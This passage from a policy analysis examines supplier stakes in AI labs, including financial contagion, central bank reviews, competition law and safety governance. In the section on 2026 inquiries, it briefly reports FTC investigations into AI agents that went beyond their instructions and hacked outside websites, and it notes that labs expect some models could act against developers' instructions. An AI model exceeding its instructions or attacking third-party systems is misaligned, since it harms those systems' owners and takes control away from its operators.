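### Why spreading stakes can make things worse first

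A cap works by spreading a lab's shares over more owners. Elliott and colleagues found that spreading ownership more widely often isn't safer at first. They distinguished integration, which is how much of each organisation the others own in total, from diversification, which is how many owners that part is spread over.

Another invented case shows the effect of diversification. Cloud companies own 60% of a lab worth $100 billion. Each has $60 billion of equity and fails if it loses more than $10 billion. The lab then collapses, and its shares lose 80% of their value.

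| Ceiling on the stake, as a share of equity | Cloud companies holding shares | Loss for each | How many fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $48 billion | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | $24 billion | 2 |
| 33% | 3 | $16 billion | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | $12 billion | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | $9.6 billion | 0 |

Imposing a 25% cap raises the number of failures from one to four, because each new owner still holds a large enough stake to fail. With a 20% cap, each company can absorb its loss, and none fail. A regulator that chose 25% because banks use it would therefore get the worst result in the table.

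Elliott and colleagues found the same hump in large random networks, where failures spread most widely when organisations have a moderate number of links. With very few links, the network splits into small separate groups and a failure cannot spread far. With a moderate number, most organisations are connected to most others, directly or indirectly, and each still depends heavily on every partner. With many links, each depends little on any one partner. Integration also has a hump-shaped effect. A company that owns a lot of other companies depends less on its own business, so it is less likely to be the first to fail, but it passes on more of any loss it receives from others.

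In AI, a few very large companies hold most of the suppliers' stakes, so the network is close to the top row of the table, except that the single holder could probably survive. The effect of a cap would depend on who bought the shares Amazon or Google had to sell. Index funds and pension savers do not fail when a holding loses value, so selling to them should reduce contagion. Selling to smaller suppliers, or to hedge funds buying on credit, would move the system towards the middle of the table.

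### What the central banks counted

Three central banks published financial stability reviews in November 2026, and all three featured AI finance prominently. Their headline totals look similar but measure different things.

| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $3 trillion | Over $4 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |
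| Debt already on balance sheets | Left out | Left out | Included |

The ECB's figure comes from *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the Bank of England's from *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's commitments, about $900 billion by its November filing, probably explain much of the gap between the Federal Reserve's figure and the ECB's. A total that includes both a lab and its suppliers can also count the same computing twice. Google, for example, has signed leases and chip orders partly to deliver what Anthropic has promised to buy.

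None of these totals is a forecast of losses. The Federal Reserve adds up payments due over decades without discounting them, and warns that the sum is not comparable with debt. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the figure from the seven companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion. Of this, $1.93 trillion was contracts to buy chips, energy and other supplies, $1.14 trillion was leases that had not begun, and $115 billion, about 4%, was guarantees for other companies. Alphabet accounted for $51.4 billion of those guarantees, Broadcom for $29 billion and Meta for $28 billion. Adding Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which it signed in August after the date of the filings, raises the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

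A cap on counterparty exposure would count the guarantees and leave out nearly all the rest, because a company's promise to pay its own landlord gives it no claim on anyone. The landlord's lenders have the exposure. The other 93% is still risky because developers borrow against those leases, and a hyperscaler would owe the rent even if its AI business disappointed.

Borrowing is smaller than the promises but has grown very fast. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023, Lichtenberg reports from the Federal Reserve's review. This debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers alone to issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according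 to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The 8% share is lower than the 31% partly because it leaves out chipmakers and data-centre operators.

### How worried they are

The gloomiest comparison comes from six ECB economists, who listed features that the AI boom shares with the years before 2008. These include debts that are not reported as debt, revenue that depends on financing from the seller, and loans that last longer than the assets they paid for. Lichtenberg adds the case of Citigroup, which in December 2007 took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles back onto its own books to prevent fire sales.

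Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a modern counterpart. A joint venture borrowed $27 billion to build it, and the investment firm Blue Owl owned 80% of the venture, which kept all of the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Meta rents the site and guarantees the buildings' value at the end of the lease. Cape Fear Advisors found that Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it thinks it is unlikely to have to pay. The rent and the guarantee both depend on Meta.

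Under the ECB's downside case, earnings disappoint and this debt gradually reaches the companies' balance sheets, raising their measured borrowing and lowering their credit ratings. The process is gradual because data-centre leases last fifteen years or more and most of the lenders behind them cannot ask for their money early. Citigroup, by contrast, moved its assets onto its balance sheet within weeks because its vehicles relied on short-term funding that investors had stopped providing.

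Barr was calmer, saying that direct losses worried him less because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. His main worry was that a sharp fall in prices would force indebted hedge funds to sell. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve's review also notes that the big technology companies could end up absorbing the losses of weaker ones, so they have more at stake than their balance sheets suggest. Absorbing those losses would hurt the strong companies' shareholders but help everyone further along the chain, at least while those companies stayed strong.

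The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress in one market more likely to spread to another. Somewhat reassuringly, it also reports that investors' expectations of AI earnings swung repeatedly between July and November with limited effects on other markets. Those swings were small compared with a lab's bankruptcy, so this is only a mild test. At the same time, the Bank was confident enough in British banks to announce lower capital requirements, which could free up £175 billion of lending, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026).

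Market participants have become more nervous about AI. In a survey for the Federal Reserve in September and October, 20 of 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms named it as a leading risk to the financial system, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. The sample is very small, and some contacts were thinking of cyberattacks rather than debt. The Kansas City Fed bulletin *Beyond Valuations* argues that the financial risks go beyond mispriced shares and may include long-term structural shifts. Regulators tend to watch for a crash, which is a different problem from a decade of half-empty buildings with debts still to pay.

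### Lucent and its customers

The closest historical test of the AI deals came in the late 1990s, when telecoms equipment makers financed their customers. New phone and internet companies were racing to build networks and had little money of their own. By 2000 Lucent, formerly the equipment arm of AT&T, had promised its customers about $8 billion in credit. Nortel had promised about $3 billion and Cisco about $2.4 billion. Together, that is roughly $26 billion in today's money.

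In October 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that connected office buildings by radio instead of cable, mainly so that Winstar could buy Lucent equipment. Lucent's equity was then about $5.5 billion, so a 25% cap that counted the full commitment would have blocked the deal. Two years later, just before the crash, boom-time profits and shares issued to buy other companies had raised Lucent's equity to about $26 billion. The same commitment was then under 8% of equity, and the cap would have allowed it. The cap would also have allowed Motorola's loans to Telsim, a Turkish mobile operator, which came to about $2 billion, or 11% of Motorola's equity at the end of 2000.

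Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, shortly after Lucent refused it a further advance. Lucent was short of money by then, so trouble passed from supplier to customer, as Barr's remark about essential funding suggests it could in AI. Many other young phone companies failed in the same two years. Each was a modest exposure, but they had all bet on the same growth in internet traffic, and large-exposure caps are weakest against this kind of shared risk.

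Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. Its net losses over those years were about $28 billion. The first figure is before tax and the second after, so they are not strictly comparable, but the loans were clearly a minor part of the damage. Lucent's annual sales fell from about $34 billion to about $12 billion, and it had to write off acquisitions and close factories. Without the loans, it would have sold less in the boom and perhaps fallen less far, but it would still have lost most of its customers.

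Today's $100 billion of supplier equity and $220 billion of guarantees come to about twelve times what the three telecoms suppliers had promised, after inflation. But today's suppliers are far richer. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter, while Lucent's operations produced almost no cash even at the height of the boom. According to the Federal Reserve's review, strong cash flows spared the hyperscalers much borrowing until this year. Barr said their cumulative investment and debt had not yet passed the telecoms companies' totals, though Yicai reports that the pace of investment may soon do so.

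Lenders may recover less than they did after the 2001 telecom crash. Fibre-optic cable that nobody needed then could still carry traffic ten years later, but an AI chip may be worth little after five. The buildings and power connections should hold their value better than the chips.

### Debt, runs and missing information

The telecoms crash and the fall in internet shares wiped out about $5 trillion of stock-market value between 2000 and 2002, but the United States had a short, mild recession and no large American bank failed. Losses on risky US mortgages a few years later were much smaller, with early estimates of around $500 billion, yet they nearly brought down the world's banking system. Shareholders, who cannot ask for their money back, bore most of the stock-market losses, while much of the mortgage losses fell on banks and investment vehicles that had to renew their borrowing every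 few weeks.

The best argument against applying a bank-style cap to suppliers' stakes in labs is that it could make the labs more likely to fail while making the suppliers only a little safer. If Anthropic's shares fell to nothing, Amazon would report a large loss, but it has no depositors and would not have to sell assets to meet withdrawals. Equity from a rich supplier is about the safest money a lab can have, because the lab never has to repay it. If a cap stopped a chipmaker from buying $20 billion of a lab's shares and the lab borrowed the money at 8% instead, it would owe $1.6 billion in interest a year, even when business was bad.

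The same argument doesn't apply to guarantees. A guarantee encourages others to lend, so it tends to add debt to the system, and the guarantor has to pay in cash at a bad time. Barr pointed out that some large companies guarantee the resale value of chips or data centres that secure loans, and so would bear the loss if lenders sold them in a slump. A chipmaker that does this is guaranteeing the price of its own product. A cap that counted guarantees but not shares would be more useful, although it would cover only the $220 billion and not the trillions in leases.

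Something like a slow run is already happening at the funds that lend to smaller companies. Yicai reported that by the autumn of 2026 the share prices of business development companies had fallen, funds were still restricting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than arriving. Restricting withdrawals prevents a panic sale, but a fund with more money leaving than arriving cannot easily refinance a neocloud. A cap on suppliers would not affect these funds. The banks' own limits, which kept them from taking on more Oracle debt, would affect the funds only by shifting more of the lending to them.

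Nobody has a full picture of who would lose what. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues that the Federal Reserve needs much better data on where the borrowing, the short-term funding and the final exposures sit. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in its review that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge. This uncertainty could spread a failure, because investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may pull out of sound funds too. The model of Elliott and colleagues leaves this effect out because it assumes everyone knows who owns what.

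Banks must report large exposures to their supervisor and keep them under a ceiling. For AI, the reporting might be more valuable than the ceiling. A regulator that knew which lab stood behind each vehicle, and which company had guaranteed it, could add up the exposures to a single tenant. At present it has only quarterly filings that name few customers, and nothing for private companies.

Gomes, writing about interest rates, also argues that an overheated boom eventually shows up in the data, but the productivity a country loses because something wasn't built never does. This is a reason for caution about any limit that slows investment, since the harm from a strict cap would be hard to measure even afterwards. The point applies less to a reporting duty, which would stop no deal, but there the harder problem would be speed. Nvidia signed the industry's largest guarantee seven weeks after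 the date of the Federal Reserve's latest figures, and a supervisor who saw the same filings twice a year would usually be at least one such deal behind.

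## Competition: whether limits would open the market or close it

A cap on suppliers' stakes might be worth having to protect competition, even if it did little to limit the damage from a lab's failure. A cloud company that owns part of a lab has reason to favor that lab over its other customers and to compete with it less aggressively. But suppliers' money pays for much of the computing that lets OpenAI and Anthropic keep up with Google and Meta, so a cap could weaken the competitors it was meant to protect.

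### How a stake can distort competition

A supplier that owns shares in a customer can use them to win orders that would otherwise go to a rival. The chemical company Du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and by 1946 it supplied about two thirds of the carmaker's paints and finishes. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that Du Pont owed this position partly to its shares, and Du Pont later had to give them up. US law can therefore reach a supplier's minority stake, even decades after the purchase.

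A stake can also decide which lab gets scarce capacity. Suppose a cloud company has room for one more large customer. An independent lab offers a price that would leave the cloud company $3 billion in profit. Another lab, in which the cloud company owns 15%, is short of cash and offers a price that would leave only $2 billion. Either lab would be worth $10 billion more if it got the capacity. Choosing the lab it partly owns would give the cloud company $2 billion in profit plus $1.5 billion from its share of that lab's gain, or $3.5 billion in total, so it turns the independent lab away. With a stake below 10%, it would have chosen the independent lab.

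A company gains less from beating a competitor it partly owns. Amazon sells its own Nova models and owns 14.6% of Anthropic. If a customer is worth $100 of profit to whichever company wins it, Amazon gets $100 if it wins the customer and $14.60 through its shares if the customer chooses Claude. Winning is worth only $85.40 more than losing, and the fee Amazon keeps when it resells Claude narrows the gap further. This holds even though Amazon's shares carry no votes.

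Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI cut its prices and took customers who had earned Anthropic $1 billion, but made only $600 million from them at the lower prices. A shareholder with 10% of OpenAI alone would gain $60 million, but one with 10% of each lab would lose $40 million overall and would prefer that the labs not compete for each other's customers. It could act on that preference only if it had some influence over OpenAI, for example by setting the price OpenAI pays for computing.

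A cloud provider that supplies a lab sees its business closely, which makes the provider a good judge of the lab's credit. The same knowledge could help the provider compete with the lab, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models.

A bank-style cap is poorly suited to these harms because it limits the value of the stake, while the harms depend on the percentage of the lab the investor owns. A cap of 25% of the investor's capital would reduce Amazon's stake in Anthropic but let Amazon own all of a lab worth $100 billion.

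### What the FTC's staff found

The best evidence of how suppliers behave in practice is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It did so under its power to study business practices, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent information until September 2024, and the staff published their findings in January 2025 with many passages redacted. The staff often say only that "at least one" partnership had a given feature, and they take no view on whether anything they describe was illegal.

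All three partnerships required the lab to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff call "circular spending". Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, which had reportedly invested $2.55 billion. One company had said publicly that different teams negotiated its investments and its cloud contracts, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One also noted that it risked little by building capacity for its partner, because it could use or resell that capacity if the lab ran out of money.

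The contracts also limited the labs' dealings with other companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud, or keep a better version for itself to attract customers. Terms like these stop a lab from undercutting its partner, and they would work just as well if the partner owned no shares in the lab.

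Some investors also had the right to consult the lab's management, and at least one partnership entitled the investor to advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

The clearest evidence in the documents is about the information cloud companies gained from their partnerships. One received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that would show what infrastructure AI would need for years ahead. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. There is also some evidence of weaker competition. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on developing models when they had already invested in a lab. But another company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models could compete, so an investment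 can either discourage a cloud company from developing rival models or support it while it does so.

One company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips. A company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts. This is consistent with clouds favouring their partners, but it is weak evidence that shareholdings were the cause, because a lab that signed a contract of the same size without selling any shares would have taken the same chips.

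The staff also considered how hard it is for a lab to leave its cloud provider. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its published code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Software written for one maker's chips often won't run on another's, and labs could use Amazon's and Google's chips only through those companies' clouds. That is now less true of Google's chips, because a separately financed vehicle buys them and leases them to Anthropic.

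The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how to interpret this. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the study but called its section on possible harms speculation, noting that the study had taken less than a year and covered only five companies. He wrote that readers should skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But Ferguson, who became the agency's chair three days after issuing the statement, also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken a threat to themselves.

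### Why merger law left the stakes alone

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at five partnerships and opposed none. It can review a deal if the buyer gains "material influence", the ability to sway the other company's commercial policy, or moves from influence to actual control. The other company must also be large enough in Britain, and the CMA has only four months to act once the deal is public.

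| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor gain influence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, by hiring the core team | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | Outside merger law, because Anthropic was too small in Britain |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Outside merger law |
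| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, but in 2019 | Outside merger law, because Microsoft had not since gained control |

The last case took fifteen months. The CMA opened it after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later with Microsoft's support. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft influenced those events but did not drive them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign.

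The CMA also found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it supplied OpenAI's computing. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, found new investors and got permission to buy computing elsewhere. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but could not dictate its policy.

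Timing mattered more than the size of the stake. The CMA believes that Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, when it invested $1 billion and OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. The four-month window for review had long passed by the time OpenAI became important. Microsoft later invested at least $12 billion more, but this did not count as a new merger because Microsoft already had influence. A lab's biggest investors usually arrive early, so a law that applies only when influence begins will tend to miss them.

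The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) based its conclusion on Google's limited rights as a shareholder. Google had no votes and no board seat, and although it could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had influence, because Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any British market. It also says that a contract for computing can create material influence if the lab comes to depend on the supplier, so Britain could in principle treat a supplier with no shares as having acquired influence over a lab.

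The threshold has since risen to £100 million, but Anthropic has grown so much that its British sales would almost certainly exceed it. The CMA would still need a new event to review, such as Amazon or Google converting its shares into voting shares.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a smaller lab, shows what merger law can cover. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* explains that the CMA treated the transfer of Inflection's core team and rights to its technology as the purchase of a business. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had little presence in Britain.

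TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' view that government pressure on regulators to promote growth may have influenced the decision. That's possible, but OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft during the inquiry. The European Commission had already decided in June 2024 that Microsoft's investment fell outside its merger rules, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control.

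### The inquiries of 2026

The FTC's best-known AI inquiry of 2026 is about safety. In September the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, after the companies disclosed cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions and hacking outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded records of such incidents from the two labs. Neither article describes an inquiry into who owns the labs. The FTC has also reportedly been looking at Microsoft's AI and cloud practices, which is closer to the question of ownership stakes.

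European regulators have approached the problem through the cloud market. In July 2025 a CMA panel recommended that the CMA consider using its new digital markets powers on Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began to examine whether their clouds should fall under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules of conduct for the largest platforms. Such rules could limit the terms that make it hard to leave a cloud, whether or not the provider owns part of its customer.

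### Two views of the partnerships

In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, the independent economist Sumit Sharma (2026) argues that the United States should use its existing law to make the companies unwind their stakes. Sharma regards the FTC staff's study as a playbook for bringing cases. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines, which set out how the agencies assess deals, have a section on minority stakes that lists most of the harms described above: influence over the other company, a weaker incentive to compete with it and access to its secrets. US law also bars the same person from serving on the boards of competing companies.

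Sharma's strongest evidence concerns Microsoft's motives. Emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. Scott supported the investment anyway, and wrote that "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS", Amazon's cloud. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft's leaders also gave their views on who should join OpenAI's board, which is unusual for a passive minority investor.

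These emails would help in a case like Du Pont's. But a supplier that pays to keep a customer from going to a rival is also competing for that customer, and OpenAI got $1 billion in 2019 that few others would have given it. A court would have to decide whether Microsoft's money mainly helped create a competitor or mainly tied one to Microsoft.

Sharma also claims that unwinding the stakes would deflate the AI bubble and keep one company's failure from spreading. Selling Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, together worth about $309 billion at the listing price, would probably lower Anthropic's share price, but nobody can say by how much. The buyers would be pension funds and other investors who now have less at stake. Unwinding the stakes would also only partly contain a failure, since much of the damage would spread through lost orders and debts.

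Meyers and Bourreau (2025) are much less worried in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. They see low barriers to entry, heavy investment by companies large and small, and great uncertainty about which products will succeed. They advise against acting in advance because the problems regulators have identified are mostly predictions. They say that partnerships between cloud providers and labs "have strong efficiency effects" and that regulators should monitor them, especially any exclusive terms, but not block them as a class. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the project but bear no responsibility for its conclusions.

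Since Meyers and Bourreau wrote in July 2025, their view has gained some support, as exclusive terms have become rarer and new cloud companies have won very large contracts. But the Anthropic stakes have also come to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Nvidia has begun to guarantee its customers' rent. A company has a much stronger reason to protect a $161 billion stake than a $4 billion one.

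The disagreement is about whether other investors would replace the money that the labs get from their suppliers. If they would, the stakes do harm for little benefit, but otherwise OpenAI and Anthropic could not compete without them.

### Companies that own their labs

The main objection to a cap is that it would not restrict the most integrated companies. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Google, Microsoft and Amazon each design chips, run clouds, develop models and sell products that use them. Together they have about 62% of cloud revenue. A cap on stakes would not count what a company spends on its own lab, because that spending is not exposure to a counterparty. The essay proposes making all three companies sell their clouds, a far more drastic remedy than a cap.

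Google is the clearest example. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, the lab that now builds its Gemini models, reportedly for more than $500 million. Under a 25% cap, Google would have to sell part of its 13.4% stake in Anthropic but could spend as much as it liked on Gemini, including the proceeds. Meta also funds its own models. Alphabet and Meta each took in more than $100 billion in cash from operations in 2025, so either could match the largest private funding round in history within about a year without outside investors.

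A cap could also push labs to merge with richer companies. In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, Musk's lab, in a share exchange that valued xAI at about $250 billion. xAI was spending far more on training models than it earned, and the merger gave it access to SpaceX's cash and to the money SpaceX could raise by listing its shares. No cap was in force, and xAI had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia only a month before. Musk also controlled both companies, which made the merger unusually easy. The case shows that a lab may prefer a rich parent company even when it can still get money from suppliers, and a cap would make that choice more attractive.

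Smaller labs are more likely than large ones to disappear in this way. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired the leaders of a struggling AI start-up (Inflection, Character.ai and Adept) and licensed its technology. The FTC staff quote a venture capital firm that described such deals as "Big Tech consolidating AI talent". A limit on shareholdings would not cover them, because the buyer does not have to own any shares. Amazon or Microsoft could hardly absorb Anthropic or OpenAI so quietly, because each lab is worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars and merger authorities would certainly review a takeover.

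A cap need not favour integrated companies if it comes with stricter rules on taking over labs and their staff. Without such rules, a cloud company could lawfully own a lab outright but not own a fifth of a valuable one, even though the cap is meant to protect independent labs.

### Whether the money would come from elsewhere

OpenAI's funding round in early 2026 gives an idea of how much the labs rely on their suppliers for money. It raised about $122 billion, including $50 billion promised by Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Without those two, the other investors would have had to put in nearly three times as much to reach the same total. Some of the others, such as SoftBank, also had business ties to OpenAI. Investors without such ties would probably not have supplied the whole sum at the same price.

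But a 25% cap on shares and loans would not have stopped the round. Amazon's $50 billion was about 12% of its own equity, and Nvidia's $30 billion was 13%. Only a ban on supplier stakes, or a much lower cap, might have blocked these investments. Counting guarantees toward the cap would matter more to OpenAI, because of Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site.

Anthropic relies less on its suppliers for money, and it can now sell shares on the stock market. Amazon and Google would have to sell some of their Anthropic shares, but that would not take money out of the company. They would also be unable to invest whatever remained of the up to $50 billion they had promised for later, so Anthropic would have to raise it from the public. That is much easier for Anthropic than for an unlisted lab, at least while investors remain keen on AI.

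A bank-style cap of a quarter of the investor's equity would barely affect younger labs, because no stake in a small company comes close to that share of Amazon's or Nvidia's equity. The cap would affect the labs' smaller suppliers more. A neocloud with $4 billion of equity could invest at most $1 billion in any lab, while Amazon could invest $100 billion. Counting purchase commitments toward the cap as well would make the cloud market more concentrated.

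### What several investors did for the labs

Taking money from more than one supplier has helped the labs most in their dealings with the first supplier. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. The following January, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity and kept only the right to match other offers. The CMA thought the new money and the looser terms both made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft gave up the right to match in October 2025. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been able to sell its products through any cloud, although Microsoft's cloud still gets them first.

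OpenAI made a large spending commitment at each step. In the October 2025 agreement, it committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, and when Amazon invested in February 2026, it agreed to spend a further $100 billion with Amazon over eight years. New investors therefore spread OpenAI's orders over more suppliers but did not end the link between owning its shares and receiving its orders.

Anthropic had two rival cloud providers as investors from 2023 and now has three. It may have got better prices by making its suppliers compete, but outsiders cannot check because the contracts are partly secret. It has also become one of the most sought-after customers in the industry, which would have improved its bargaining position whoever owned its shares.

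A cap that brings more investors into each lab can also lead investors to hold shares in more labs. If a cap forced Amazon to reduce its stake in Anthropic, Amazon could put the money into OpenAI, and it would then have less reason to want either lab to undercut the other. A rule against holding shares in two rival labs would prevent this, but Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would each have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lab that lost one of them would have fewer rich suppliers competing for its business.

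## Safety governance: whether the ties weaken control over dangerous AI

A supplier with a large stake in a lab may also affect how careful the lab is with its models. Frontier labs expect some future models to be dangerous because they could, for example, help people attack computer systems or could act against their developers' instructions. Most labs have promised to hold such models back. Doing so costs money, and a supplier that owns part of the lab and sells it computing would bear some of that cost, so it has a reason to press for release.

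### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's investors had no vote on such decisions in 2023. A charity controlled the company, and the charity's directors were bound by its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) notes that investors could earn at most 100 times their investment.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft was the largest investor, but it had no seat on the board and could not overrule it. Three days later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, which said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.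 On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the new board, a position it gave up in July 2024.

Legal control of a lab is much less effective if the staff can leave and carry on the same work elsewhere. Nadella told an interviewer during the crisis that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft had also not yet paid part of the money it had promised, according to press reports at the time.

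The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Microsoft therefore did not overturn a decision to hold back a model. The employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft also had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. A bank-style cap on exposure would not have changed anything, because Microsoft's $13 billion commitment was about 6% of its equity in mid-2023. Microsoft's job offer was credible because the company had computing capacity and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and neither would count as exposure.

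A smaller episode involved the joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to approve new models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without that approval. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it. Again, Microsoft's licence let it go ahead, and a customer with the same licence but no shares could have done the same.

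Investors' money has had a clearer effect on OpenAI's legal structure. The funding round of October 2024 reportedly let investors ask for their money back unless OpenAI became a more conventional company within two years. SoftBank said in 2025 that it could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year. OpenAI dropped a plan to end the charity's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The reorganisation it completed that October removed the limit on investors' returns, but the charity kept the right to appoint the company's directors, which the state officials had helped preserve. A limit on suppliers alone would have made little difference, because the pressure came from financial investors too.

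### Votes and other levers at Anthropic

Anthropic's cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, have little formal power over the company because their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's listing document describes a special share, held by the seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Those votes help elect only a minority of the directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses the rest.

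Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's S-1 filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not one specialised in AI safety. The people who could override the Trust are therefore insiders, many of whom own a lot of Anthropic stock, and not the cloud companies.

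If a cap forced Amazon to sell its non-voting shares, the sale would create new votes, because such shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated investor buys them. The founders would still have 50.1% of the votes, and the new votes would dilute only those of other ordinary shareholders.

Suppliers could still apply pressure through money and computing. Google's promise of up to $30 billion more depends partly on revenue targets. If holding back a model kept Anthropic's revenue below one of those targets, the company would lose the next instalment as well as the sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, so they lose fees when a new version is late. All of this is inference from the contracts, because nobody has published evidence of a supplier pressing Anthropic to release a model. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,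 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

### The cost of slowing down

Anthropic must pay for much of the computing it has ordered even if few customers want its AI, but its income is far less certain. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can cut their spending with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

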